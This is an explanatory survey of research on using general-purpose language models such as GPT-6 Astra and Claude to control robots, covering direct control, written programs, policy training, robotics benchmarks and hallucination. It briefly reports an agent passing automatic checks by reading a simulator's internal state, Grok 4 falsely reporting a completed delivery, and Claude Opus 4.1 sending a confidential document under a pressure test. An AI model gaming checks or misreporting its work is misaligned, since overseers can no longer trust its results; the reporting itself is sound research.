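Phillip Isola, a professor at MIT, published *Robot-Use Agents* (2026) four days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He argues that an LLM that can use a calculator, a web browser or a whole computer could use a robot in much the same way, and he pictures Claude as the puppeteer of a robot body. The robot's maker would only have to give the model access to the sensors and motors over the internet. The robot would send camera images to a data centre and receive commands back.

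Companies now usually put a customised model on each type of robot, which takes a lot of engineering. If a general-purpose model controlled the robot from a data centre, the robot would need no new chips or sensors, and a car might be as easy to connect as a factory arm. Isola accepts that LLM-controlled robots still perform far worse than dedicated systems. He mainly expects abilities to spread faster, because each improvement in the model would reach every connected robot at once. He also warns that hackers could exploit the connection.

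Vedder thinks robot learning is following the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Developers trained LLMs first on whatever text they could collect, then on carefully chosen examples, and then by reinforcement learning, while the network design changed little. Vedder places robot learning somewhere between the first two stages. So he expects the method used to train LLMs to work for robots, which would still require physical data, whereas Isola expects already trained LLMs to work for robots. Vedder treats Astra as an example of both.

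OpenAI has reorganised itself around this idea. In November 2026 it dissolved its robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group, as unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports. Early in the year, the researchers expected to build on video models such as Sora, but they later found they could apply Astra and other general-purpose models directly to robots. Money may have mattered too, since OpenAI had reportedly lost $10.9 billion in its latest quarter and had already cut Sora. The company denies that it is retreating from robotics, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to show a humanoid in 2027.

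### Putting a block in a bowl by direct control

Astra accepts text and images and outputs only text, according to OpenAI's documentation for developers. To let it move an arm, the harness offers it a tool, such as a function that moves the gripper, and Astra outputs a call to that function with the numbers filled in. If the instruction is "put the block in the bowl", the loop runs like this:

1. The harness sends the model the instruction, the latest camera images and the position of the gripper.
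2. The model identifies the block and the bowl, estimates how far the gripper is from the block, and reasons about the next movement.
3. It outputs a command, for example three distances, three rotations and a number for the fingers.
4. The harness uses inverse kinematics to convert the command into joint angles, and the motors carry it out.
5. The harness sends new images and, if the gripper has a force sensor, its reading. The model compares them with what it intended and returns to step 2, until it judges that the block is in the bowl.

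Much of the difficulty is in turning a picture into a distance. If a camera on the gripper points straight down, an object's sideways distance from the point below the camera is

X = uZ / f

where u is the object's distance from the centre of the image in pixels, Z is the camera's height above the object, and f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 600, the camera is 40 cm above the block, and the block appears 90 pixels to the right of the centre. The block is then 6 cm to the right. If the model misjudges the position by 30 pixels and reads 120, it moves the gripper 8 cm, which is 2 cm too far. A gripper that opens 8 cm has only 1.5 cm to spare on each side of a 5 cm block, so a finger would come down on top of it.

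The model can avoid this by descending only part of the way. With the camera 10 cm above the block, a 2 cm error puts the block 120 pixels left of centre, which is easy to notice. Another misjudgement of 30 pixels would cause an error of only 0.5 cm, small enough for the gripper to fit around the block. A model with imprecise vision can therefore succeed if it moves in stages and keeps looking, although each look requires another call to the model.

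The model continues to correct its actions after the grasp. The force reading indicates whether anything is between the fingers, and an image taken after lifting shows whether the block came up with them. If the block is still on the table, the model has to detect this and try again instead of carrying an empty gripper to the bowl.

Berman and colleagues found that much of the improvement between generations of models came from getting better at correcting earlier attempts. On two of their simple control tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a pinball in the air, most models did about equally well on the first attempt, but newer ones improved much more on later attempts. The researchers invented the pinball task, so it could not have been in any model's training data.

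Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave Astra a cheap arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy. Understanding Robots calls the result after five iterations astonishingly good. Painting suits direct control because the canvas stays still while the model computes its next move.

### Writing the robot's program

Instead of choosing every movement, the model can write a program that the robot then runs. The idea comes from *Code as Policies*, by Liang and colleagues (2023). A program for the block might look like this:

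```
block = find("red block")
bowl = find("bowl")
pick_up(block)
move_above(bowl, height_cm=15)
open_gripper()
```

These five lines are easy to write because engineers have already written `find`, `pick_up` and `move_above`. They have to build such functions for every type of robot, so a success could be due more to the functions than to the model.

*CaP-X* (2026) aimed to separate the two contributions. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, researchers from NVIDIA, Berkeley, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon tested twelve models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on seven tasks ranging from lifting a cube to coordinating two arms. In a single attempt, none of the models matched the reliability of human-written programs.

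The researchers then replaced functions like `pick_up` with the steps inside them, so that a model had to outline the object in the image, process the depth data, plan the grasp and call the inverse kinematics itself. Success rates dropped sharply. Fu (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*, a dissertation that includes the study as a chapter, notes that faulty code explains only part of the drop. The other failed programs ran without errors but didn't complete the task.

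The same team recovered much of the loss without training any model. In their system, CaP-Agent0, a second model describes the scene in text and reports what changed after each step. The system also saves useful functions from successful runs and generates nine candidate programs, which a supervising model combines into one. Using only the low-level steps, CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. On a variant of LIBERO with moved objects, it did about as well as Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.5, and it handled reworded instructions better.

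The team also trained a small coding model, with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Its success rate at stacking cubes rose from 4% to 44% in simulation, and it reached 76% on a real Franka arm with no further training. The higher score on the real arm suggests conditions there were easier. Because the model wrote programs that called functions instead of processing camera images itself, differences between simulated and real images hardly affected it.

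In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's ordinary software for building agents. The agent wrote a script to control a simulated arm, ran it, read the result and revised the script. It completed 84.9% of the LIBERO tasks. The best model that Berman and colleagues tried under direct control completed 5.5%, although it was newer than Opus 4.5.

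Two advantages probably account for most of this difference. The simulator gave the agent the exact position of every object, so the agent didn't have to estimate distances from images. The agent could also retry, and averaged between 2 and 26 attempts per task depending on the difficulty. When limited to ten attempts, it completed 70.6%. Even with exact positions, it never inserted a peg into a hole, which takes sub-centimetre precision.

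Retrying is easy in a simulator, which resets the scene and reports success automatically. On a real table, somebody has to put the objects back and judge the result. An agent can also cheat an automatic check. On another set of tasks, the researchers threw out two of the agent's successes, one because the script read the simulator's internal state and the other because the script searched exhaustively through final positions. Tsui and colleagues make no claims about physical robots, but they suggest using the successful scripts as training data for VLAs.

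Anthropic has tried the approach on a real four-legged robot. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 connect to the robot's sensors, write a program to drive it, and detect a beach ball. On the four tasks that two teams of Anthropic employees had both finished in August 2025, Claude took under ten minutes on average, while the faster team had needed about three hours. However, the teams were not robotics experts, and they spent much of their time working out how to connect to the sensors.

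Claude could not get the ball back to the starting point. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball roughly the right way, but controlled it poorly. People using a hand controller succeeded because they saw the ball drift and adjusted the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the problem was Claude's program rather than the use of a program.

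HomeBody applies a similar idea to running a humanoid without a learned action policy. Humanoids are the hardest case for a general-purpose model. In Berman and colleagues' tests, no model got one to stand up from a collapsed position, and models made progress only when a pretrained policy handled the balance. The model in HomeBody therefore probably leaves balance to a faster controller and decides only where the robot goes and what it does with its hands.

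Astra can use either method. In a simulated NVIDIA test reported by unwire.hk, it succeeded 74.8% of the time when it worked in a continuous session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 66.3% of the time under direct control.

### Having the model train a policy

A coding agent can also train a small network to do the task and then let that network control the robot. The agent writes a reward function, which might give points for moving the gripper closer to the block, more for lifting it and most for getting it into the bowl. It then sets up a simulation, starts the training, looks at the result and fixes whatever went wrong. For instance, if the network learns to keep the gripper beside the block to collect the points for being close, the agent has to change the reward.

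Berman and colleagues found that, on simple tasks, nearly all the models did worse at training a policy than at writing a controller directly. Training a policy required them to define the environment, choose a reward and manage long training runs, and a poor choice in one part could spoil the others. The exception was the pinball task, where only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent policy, though it had done relatively poorly with the other interfaces. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview also trained the best policies for walking robots.

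*ENPIRE* (2026), a project involving NVIDIA's GEAR lab, moves this kind of work from the simulator to the real world, where agents improve a physical robot's policy. This requires some way to reset the scene and score each attempt, a practical difficulty that Tsui and colleagues avoided by working in simulation. If agents can reliably improve policies this way, they could take over some of the correction that Vedder says people can't keep doing by hand for every new task.

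The finished policy runs without the large model, so it can be small and fast enough to run on the robot. In that case the general-purpose model would develop the policy rather than control the robot, and it wouldn't matter if it took a minute to reply.

### What images and computer use might teach about space

LeCun and Li doubt that a model trained on text can learn how to move through space. However, developers now train their models on images and video as well as text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video.

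Images could plausibly teach a model some geometry. To match a photograph with the words "the mug behind the kettle", a network has to represent which object is nearer. Video could also teach it what happens after an object is pushed. But OpenAI describes its audiovisual material as "used through captions, transcripts, metadata, or related text representations", so Astra may have received a video of somebody pouring tea largely as text. V-JEPA 2 had to predict hidden parts of its videos, which should teach a network much more about movement than text descriptions would.

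Training on computer use may be closer to what a robot needs. The model gets a screenshot, outputs the coordinates of a click and gets another screenshot, which is nearly the same loop as guiding a gripper. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right place on a screen, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of mistakes fell by about two thirds. By the formula for the block, halving the error in pixels halves the error in centimetres. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, the score rose from 83.3% to 95.9%. According to Understanding Robots, Astra's skill at 3D modelling, with examples such as a house and a car transmission, raised the question of whether it would be good at robotics.

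Controlling a robot stops being like using a computer once the gripper touches something. A click lands exactly where the model sends it and doesn't move the button, whereas a gripper can move the object it touches. If Astra learned about space mainly from screens and images, it should be good at finding and placing objects that stay still, and worse at pushing a half-full cup or folding a shirt. Toropov's pick-and-place test supports the first half of that prediction.

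In CaP-X, by contrast, older coding models wrote worse programs when given camera images directly, and a description in words worked better. The researchers suspect that training rarely requires a model to reason about code and physical execution together. All the models in that study came out before Astra, so Astra may have overcome the problem.

### What OpenAI trained Astra on

If Vedder is right that OpenAI pretrained Astra on first-person video and teleoperation data, its skill shows what a very large model can learn from physical data. Otherwise, Astra is evidence that robot skills can emerge from general training.

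He cites only a test by the evaluator Robocurve, in which Claude Fable 5 succeeded at putting a block in a bowl 5% of the time and Astra 95%. This shows how well Astra controls an arm, but not what OpenAI trained it on.

OpenAI's own documents don't settle the matter. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions only "diverse datasets". The public summary is more detailed but doesn't mention robots, first-person video or teleoperation. The summary form has a box for data other than text, images, audio and video, which OpenAI left empty. That counts slightly against Vedder, since teleoperation recordings include streams of joint or gripper positions. But a developer could write those as text, as Google did for RT-2.

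Other entries are consistent with his claim. OpenAI says it obtained private datasets from third parties, including video, but doesn't name the suppliers or describe the contents. It also says that it and its vendors create data for "a wide variety of tasks", such as office work. First-person video of people doing housework could belong under either entry.

GizChina's *OpenAI is Training Robots in Secret* reports that about 100 people were recording demonstrations for OpenAI with GELLO, a 3D-printed controller shaped like a miniature robot arm. That doesn't show that Astra was trained on the recordings, and OpenAI's account of its reorganisation suggests that it may not have been. In that account, researchers describe finding out that general-purpose models worked on robots, which is an odd way to talk about a skill they had deliberately trained. Astra also improved at screen pointing and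 computer-aided design, which recordings of robot arms wouldn't obviously explain. These improvements suggest that it got better at spatial tasks in general.

Anthropic is clearer about its own models. Ilie and colleagues write that their progress with the robot dog was "not the result of a concerted effort" to improve robotics, and attribute it to much more general scaling. Berman and colleagues describe Claude as a chat model with no robotics training. This is the best available evidence for general scaling, but it is a developer's account of its own work. Even without a special robotics programme, Claude's training data may still have included material about robots. Berman and colleagues point out that classic control tasks appear frequently in such data.

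Anthropic made these statements in June and July 2026, when even its best model rarely completed a kitchen task under direct control, so they don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, which did so well on RoboDojo in November. General scaling therefore explains Claude's earlier, smaller gains fairly well, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of Astra's jump came from physical data. Astra shouldn't count as strong evidence for either side until OpenAI says whether it used such recordings.

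### Roboticists' objections

Zeyu Shen objects that Astra is too slow and unresponsive, and far too large to run on a robot. Both objections apply to direct control. Understanding Robots gives an estimate of trillions of parameters for a model like Astra, compared with about 15 billion for the largest VLAs in wide use. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters would need 2 terabytes of fast memory, while the VLA would need 15 gigabytes. Astra therefore has to run in a data centre, and Shen thinks robots would still need a small local model in case the connection fails. A local backup matters more for a humanoid carrying a pan of hot water than for an arm bolted to a table, which can simply stop.

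Guanya Shi, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon, sees OpenAI's reorganisation as a sign that the company no longer considers robotics a special problem. He too thinks robots need small specialised models that work without a constant network connection, according to unwire.hk. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Understanding Robots that Astra was currently "not very useful" for robotics, although its abilities had shocked people.

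Isola concedes that there is a delay and that a puppeteer may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most where a mistake could hurt someone. He suspects that researchers can overcome both problems, but gives no timetable. His reply is weaker on lost connections, because a disconnected robot could not reach even a faster model in a data centre.

A better reply is that the large model could write the program or train the policy in advance. The robot could then run without it, which makes the objections about speed and size much weaker. CaP-X proposes something similar, in which a coding agent orders the steps and recovers from mistakes while a VLA controls fine movement. However, this concedes Shen's main point, since a specialised model would still be moving the robot.

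Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs the startup Walden Robotics, raises a commercial objection. Robotics companies already have machines working in factories, where they gain experience that AI laboratories may lack. How much that experience matters depends on how Astra got its skill, which is disputed. If the skill came from recordings of physical work, companies with robots in factories own scarce data that OpenAI would have to buy or collect more of. If it came from general training, their recordings matter much less. Florence, whose company Generalist has bet heavily on physical data, thinks it is too early to tell which of today's models will dominate robotics in the long run.

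## Whether newer language models perform better on robots

General-purpose models can replace specialised ones only if progress in language models carries over to robots. The cleanest test keeps the robot, the tasks and the control interface fixed and changes only the model. But physical trials are slow, and a person usually has to reset the scene after each one. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that when the startup Pantograph tried GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on six robots, 160 attempts took a day and a half. Most robot tests therefore have only a few tasks, with a few dozen attempts at each, so a gap of several points between two models can be luck.

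### Delivering butter and fetching a ball

*Butter-Bench*, by Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at the company Andon Labs (2025), tested six LLMs on a job that needs almost no motor skill. The robot was a small wheeled platform with a camera and a laser scanner but no arm, and its own software could already map a room and avoid obstacles. The LLM chose one command at a time, such as driving a set distance, going to a point on the map, taking a photo or sending somebody a message. The test therefore covers planning but not grasping.

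The job was to "pass the butter". The researchers tested the whole delivery and five parts of it: finding the packages by the door, working out which one held butter, noticing that the recipient had moved, waiting for him to confirm he had taken the butter, and planning a long route in moves of at most four metres. Each model attempted each of the six tasks five times. Three people steered the same robot with the same commands through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

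Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models in October 2025, succeeded in 12 of its 30 attempts, or 40%. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 11 times, GPT-5 nine times and Llama 4 Maverick twice. The people averaged 95%. With so few attempts, the order of the leading models means little, but they all did far worse than the people.

Some failures were unrelated to seeing or steering. None of the models noticed that the recipient had left his place and asked where he was, while the people always did. The models waited for the recipient's confirmation in only 3 of 30 attempts. Grok 4 reported that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charging dock six seconds later. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60% on the long route, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the target, even through walls, and the failed moves happened to carry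 the robot around a corner.

Google gave one of the six, Gemini ER 1.5, extra training in reasoning about physical scenes. It succeeded eight times, four fewer than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the extra training doesn't seem to have helped with this kind of practical judgement. However, the gap is small, and ER 1.5 may be based on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose speed it matches.

The researchers also tested the models under pressure. They let the battery run low, made the model believe that the charger was broken, and asked for something improper in exchange for a repair. Claude Opus 4.1 sent them a picture of a laptop on an empty desk, with a confidential document about staff dismissals on its screen. Its message described the screen as an email inbox, so it may have misread the screen rather than shown poor judgement.

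Butter-Bench compared models from a single period, while Anthropic's robot dog experiment, Project Fetch, allows a comparison over time. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. When Ilie and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 three times in 2026, it finished five of the tasks far faster than the human teams. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved each step. Opus 4.7 wrote 1,045 lines of code, about a tenth as many as the faster team, which had Claude's help.

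Nearly all of this was programming, where language models had improved most anyway. Claude still failed to push the ball home, the only task in which the robot had to move an object. Project Fetch is therefore good evidence that general progress makes robots quicker to set up, but weak evidence about physical skill.

### Six versions of Claude on the same tests

The July 2026 experiments by Berman and colleagues come closest to changing only the model. The researchers tested twelve LLMs, including six versions of Claude from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, using one fixed prompt for each control interface and the same tasks and scoring code for every model. Most combinations of model and test had 35 attempts, and the LIBERO kitchen tasks had 200 per model.

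The composite score is a normalised average over every robot body and task except navigation. Opus 4 scored 0.115 and Mythos Preview scored 0.389, more than three times as much. The composite is not a success rate, because it averages legged robots and kitchen tasks with simple problems such as balancing a pendulum. It can therefore rise a lot while the score on one part barely changes.

Direct control of the arm was one such part. Many of the models completed none of the kitchen tasks, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%). The models improved more at the earlier stages of an attempt. Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but finished more tasks because it made fewer mistakes.

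Results with legged robots also depended on whether the model wrote a program or controlled the robot directly. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview could each write a program that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. When Opus 4.6 controlled the robot directly, it could keep it balanced but could not make it stand up. When the starting positions included lying on its back, even Opus 4.6's programs never got the robot to its feet.

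#### Navigation

The researchers tested navigation separately. A pretrained policy moved the legs, and the LLM chose only the speed and direction, based on images from a forward camera. The eleven tasks included finding a red ball in a walled arena, following a maze and returning to the start from memory. On a scale of 0 to 100, Opus 4.6 scored between 38 and 40 depending on how long it could reason, and Mythos Preview scored up to 54.

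Average scores rose between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 and again between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but roughly plateaued in between. Scores on individual tasks changed a lot in both directions. Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 at correcting an incomplete turn and 11 points higher at returning home, but its score at getting around invisible walls was 3%, down from 15%.

Practice helped the models to a limited extent. In one task, the model saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write out every movement in advance, without a camera. Most models struggled at first and improved after a few attempts, while Mythos Preview needed only one practice run. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded, even after 20 practice runs. The researchers concluded that the models were learning a particular sequence of movements and were not yet general planners.

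#### Supervising a trained policy

Every LLM that supervised the VLA MolmoAct made it perform worse on the familiar LIBERO tasks. Mythos Preview, the strongest LLM, did worse than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it overrode MolmoAct in cases where accepting the proposed movement would have worked.

Mythos Preview was the most useful supervisor on the three new tasks, and the only model to complete a significant share of them. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often as on familiar tasks, even though the proposals were now bad. Opus 4.5 and later versions accepted far fewer. With 36 attempts per model, the exact shares are uncertain, but the change in behaviour suggests that newer models are better at recognising when a policy is failing.

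#### What improved

Extra reasoning has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and code, but it helped little on most of these robot tests. On the simple control problems, newer models did worse when they reasoned for longer, possibly because they overcomplicated the solution. Exceptions included GPT-5.4, which benefited on the legged robots, and Mythos Preview, whose navigation score rose from 40 with little reasoning to 54 with the most.

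Better vision seems to explain more of the gains. Berman and colleagues replaced the camera images with written descriptions from Gemini 3.1, the model they had found best at answering questions about images. Older versions of Claude did better with the descriptions, so they must have been getting little precise information from the images. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse, which means they could use visual details that the descriptions left out. The researchers did not train these models for robotics, so their better vision looks like a general ability that carried over to robotics.

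However, no model could keep track of the robot's position for long. The researchers asked several models to steer a real four-legged robot once around the office corridors using only its camera. All of them failed, whatever software and help the researchers tried. Some missed the opening to the next corridor. Others treated a turn as finished before the robot had entered the corridor, or overshot and sent it back the way it had come. Such perception errors limit a robot even when the model plans well.

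### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

The largest jump in any of these experiments came two months later. On Robocurve's block-in-bowl task, in which the LLM controls a real arm directly, Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts (95%), compared with 5% for Claude Fable 5. In August, Robocurve had found that Claude Opus 5 could put a block in a bowl with a piece of paper over it, but it took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for a specialised model.

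Astra did far worse on Robocurve's puzzle-piece task, with 2 successes in 20 attempts, than on the bowl task, with 19 out of 20. Even 20 attempts are enough to distinguish these results. If every attempt at a task had the same chance of success, the true rate would probably be between about 3% and 30% for the puzzle piece and between about 76% and 99% for the bowl. The most likely reason for the difference is that the bowl task allows an error of a few centimetres, while a puzzle piece presumably has to fit.

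RoboDojo, a set of tests from universities including Hong Kong, Berkeley and Tsinghua, showed the same unevenness across many more tasks. Its 42 simulated tasks cover generalisation, precision, memory, long sequences of steps and open-ended requests. Each model normally gets 50 attempts at each task, or 2,100 in total. Astra briefly ranked first, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5 and MolmoAct2. According to Understanding Robots, it did very well on tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models had the opposite pattern.

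A ranking like this depends on how many tasks of each type the test contains. Suppose a general-purpose model succeeds at 80% of knowledge tasks and 20% of precise ones, while a specialised model succeeds at 40% and 50%. If a share q of the tasks needs knowledge, their averages are

general-purpose: 20 + 60q  specialised: 50 − 10q

and they are equal when q = 3/7, or 18 of 42 tasks. With 20 knowledge tasks, the general-purpose model would lead by about 49% to 45%. With 16, it would trail by about 43% to 46%. These percentages are invented, but Understanding Robots reached the same conclusion about the real leaderboard, where a couple more tasks that Astra was weak at might have put another model first. RoboDojo has since separated agents such as Astra from VLAs and world models.

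The specialised models on such leaderboards also may not be the best ones. Most American entries come from organisations that release their models openly, such as the Allen Institute for AI and NVIDIA. Physical Intelligence's entry, π0.5, dates from 2025. Newer models such as Generalist's GEN-1.5 and Skild's S1 are missing, because the leading American companies mostly publish videos and their own figures. Astra beat the specialised models that anyone could test, but these results don't show whether it would beat the rest.

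The same caution applies to RoboLab-120, NVIDIA's simulated test, in which Astra reached 74.8%. NVIDIA's researchers ran two specialised models themselves and got 36.8% for Cosmos3-Nano-Policy and 28.0% for π0.5. According to unwire.hk, the often quoted 51.0% for the best specialised model comes from the public leaderboard, not the same test session. Astra had a large lead in both comparisons, although NVIDIA had not fine-tuned it on robot data.

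These scores for OpenAI's models all come from other organisations. OpenAI registered a stand at the November robotics conference in Austin, but unwire.hk reports that it was empty, with no demonstrations.

### A simulated humanoid in November 2026

On 25 November, Artificial Analysis published AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, which tests nine recent LLMs on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. According to a summary on the same site as Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), a model practises each of ten household and industrial tasks five times and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Practice lets a model learn from its mistakes, as newer versions of Claude did on the pendulum.

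The model writes programs to move the robot, and a separate controller keeps the robot balanced. This removes the problem that defeated every model in Anthropic's humanoid tests. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, gives scores out of 100, with partial credit for unfinished tasks:

| Developer | Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, larger model | GPT-6 Astra | 46.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 |
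| OpenAI, cheaper model | GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.1 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5 | Gemini 4 Neon | 46.2 |

The ninth model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 48.2. OpenAI's larger model gained 25 points in about ten weeks and Anthropic's Fable gained 28, while Google's gain was too small to be meaningful. Artificial Analysis also reported that Neon had only a small improvement in general ability over a different Gemini 4 model, Carbon.

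Most of the successes came in tasks that need little gripping. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. GPT-6.2 Astra also earned full marks on the tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor. It completed 61 of its 100 attempts overall, so if those four tasks account for 40 successes, it completed only 21 of the 60 attempts at the other six.

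None of the models put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed only five dishes in the rack. Grasping was the persistent problem. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms instead of closing its fingers around it. That is a sensible way around a weak grip, but it wouldn't work for small, soft items such as socks.

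In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis made one dish breakable and told the models that it was fragile. Seven of the nine models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, broke it at least once. The result is hard to interpret as a rate, but the warning did not make most models handle the dish gently enough. People know roughly how hard to hold an unfamiliar dish from having held others.

### Which results can be compared

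| Test and date | Robot | How the model controlled it | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butter-Bench, October 2025 | Real, wheeled | Ready-made commands | 30 per model | Gemini 2.5 Pro 40%, people 95% |
| Project Fetch, June 2026 | Real, four-legged | Written programs | 3 | Opus 4.7 finished five tasks but could not return the ball |
| Claude plays robotics, July 2026: composite | Mostly simulated, several bodies | Several interfaces | Mostly 35 per setting | Opus 4 0.115, Mythos Preview 0.389 |
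| Claude plays robotics: kitchen tasks | Simulated arm | Direct control | 200 per model | 0% to 5.5% |
| Robocurve, September 2026: block in bowl | Real arm | Direct control | 20 for Astra | Fable 5 5%, GPT-6 Astra 95% |
| Robocurve: puzzle piece | Real arm | Direct control | 20 | GPT-6 Astra 10% |
| RoboDojo, September 2026 | Simulated arms | Agent without a trained policy | 50 per task | GPT-6 Astra briefly first |
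| RoboLab-120, reported November 2026 | Simulated | Coding agent, or direct control | No figure | GPT-6 Astra 74.8%, or 66.3% |
| AA-Robotics-Sim, November 2026 | Simulated humanoid | Written programs above a balance controller | 100 per model | GPT-6 Astra 46.1, GPT-6.2 Astra 71.0 |

Scores in the same row come from the same tasks, so they can be compared. The rows for Anthropic's composite, Robocurve's block and the simulated humanoid each compare an older model with a newer one. Project Fetch is a looser comparison because Opus 4.1 had made only a preliminary attempt. The two RoboLab-120 figures compare interfaces and involve only one LLM.

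The figures in the last column aren't comparable with one another. The 5.5% on the kitchen tasks, the 95% with a block and the 71 on a humanoid each come from a different robot, task and scoring rule. LIBERO includes 40 different tasks, while Robocurve's 95% is for a single short one. The 71 includes partial credit, unlike the 95%.

Even a well-designed test of one robot skill may be a poor guide to other skills. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August, a robot beat the human record for the 100 metres, but the robots in that race stopped by running into a barrier, and one caught fire. A single index can summarise language-model tests because, as Understanding Robots points out, their scores mostly rise and fall together, but robotics has no such index.

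The software around the model, called the harness, can also matter as much as a new model generation, as the cursor did for Mythos Preview. In a later Robocurve test, better control tools doubled Astra's success at standing bottles upright. So a developer who improves the model and the harness together can't attribute the whole gain to the model.

### Whether general ability becomes physical skill

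Newer models did better in every row that allows a fair comparison. The gains are too large and too widespread to be luck, and they appeared on real robot arms as well as in simulators. Anthropic's results are still the strongest evidence that general progress caused them. Its models got better at using images, revising a program after a failure and recognising when another policy was going wrong, all of which also help with ordinary computer work.

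A model's overall ability is still a poor guide to how well it will run a robot. Fable 5.2 ranks above GPT-6.2 Astra on Artificial Analysis' general index, but scored 13.5 points lower on the humanoid test. That test requires models to write code, and Epoch AI rated Fable 5.1 slightly better than GPT-6 Astra at software engineering, yet GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 17 points. Something other than programming skill must account for that lead, plausibly Astra's better spatial ability, which may or may not come from recordings of physical work.

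Robocurve's jump from 5% to 95% is also too steep for general progress to explain easily. Part of it could come from small improvements compounding across steps. If putting a block in a bowl took ten steps and any mistake ruined the attempt, a 5% success rate would require the model to get each step right 74% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05, and a 95% success rate would require 99.5%. But the error rate per step would still have had to fall from 26% to 0.5%, about fiftyfold. If the model could correct some mistakes along the way, the required drop would be smaller, though probably still larger than an ordinary improvement between two models.

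Transfer from language models to robots looks weakest in controlling contact between the hand and an object. The newest models have improved much more at deciding where the hand should go than at controlling this contact. Astra's failures with the puzzle piece and the tubes occurred on one robot and harness, the failures with laundry and dishes on another, and Claude's trouble with the beach ball on a third, so one badly designed test is less likely to be to blame. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if images and text teach a model where things are but teach it little about force and friction.

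If models that nobody had trained on robots improved at precise skills, that would be the best evidence against this reading. Such evidence is becoming harder to get, because once developers train their general-purpose models for robots, a higher score on a robot no longer shows that the skill came from language, code or pictures. In June 2026, Anthropic could still describe its progress as a by-product of general scaling. By November, it was announcing Fable 5.2's results on RoboDojo, and OpenAI had moved its robotics researchers into its main research group.

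## Whether hallucination rules out a language model as controller

Newer models control robots better, but they can still be confidently wrong. A person talking with an LLM can check a doubtful claim before acting on it, but an LLM-controlled robot acts on a false claim without that check. How serious this is depends on why models state falsehoods and whether the robot can detect the mistake in time.

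### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, attribute such answers to both pretraining and the training that follows it.

In pretraining, a network learns to match the statistics of its training text. It can learn what a birthday looks like, but no pattern connects a person's name to a date. Kalai and colleagues prove that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones:

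share of false statements ≥ 2 × (share misjudged) − small corrections

Here "share misjudged" is the error rate the model would have if it judged an even mixture of true and false statements. The corrections are small if there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, and if the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. In that case, a model that misjudges 10% of such statements will make false statements at least about 20% of the time. The researchers also show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

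Some errors occur even when the prompt contains all the information the model needs. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, because the network processes tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly.

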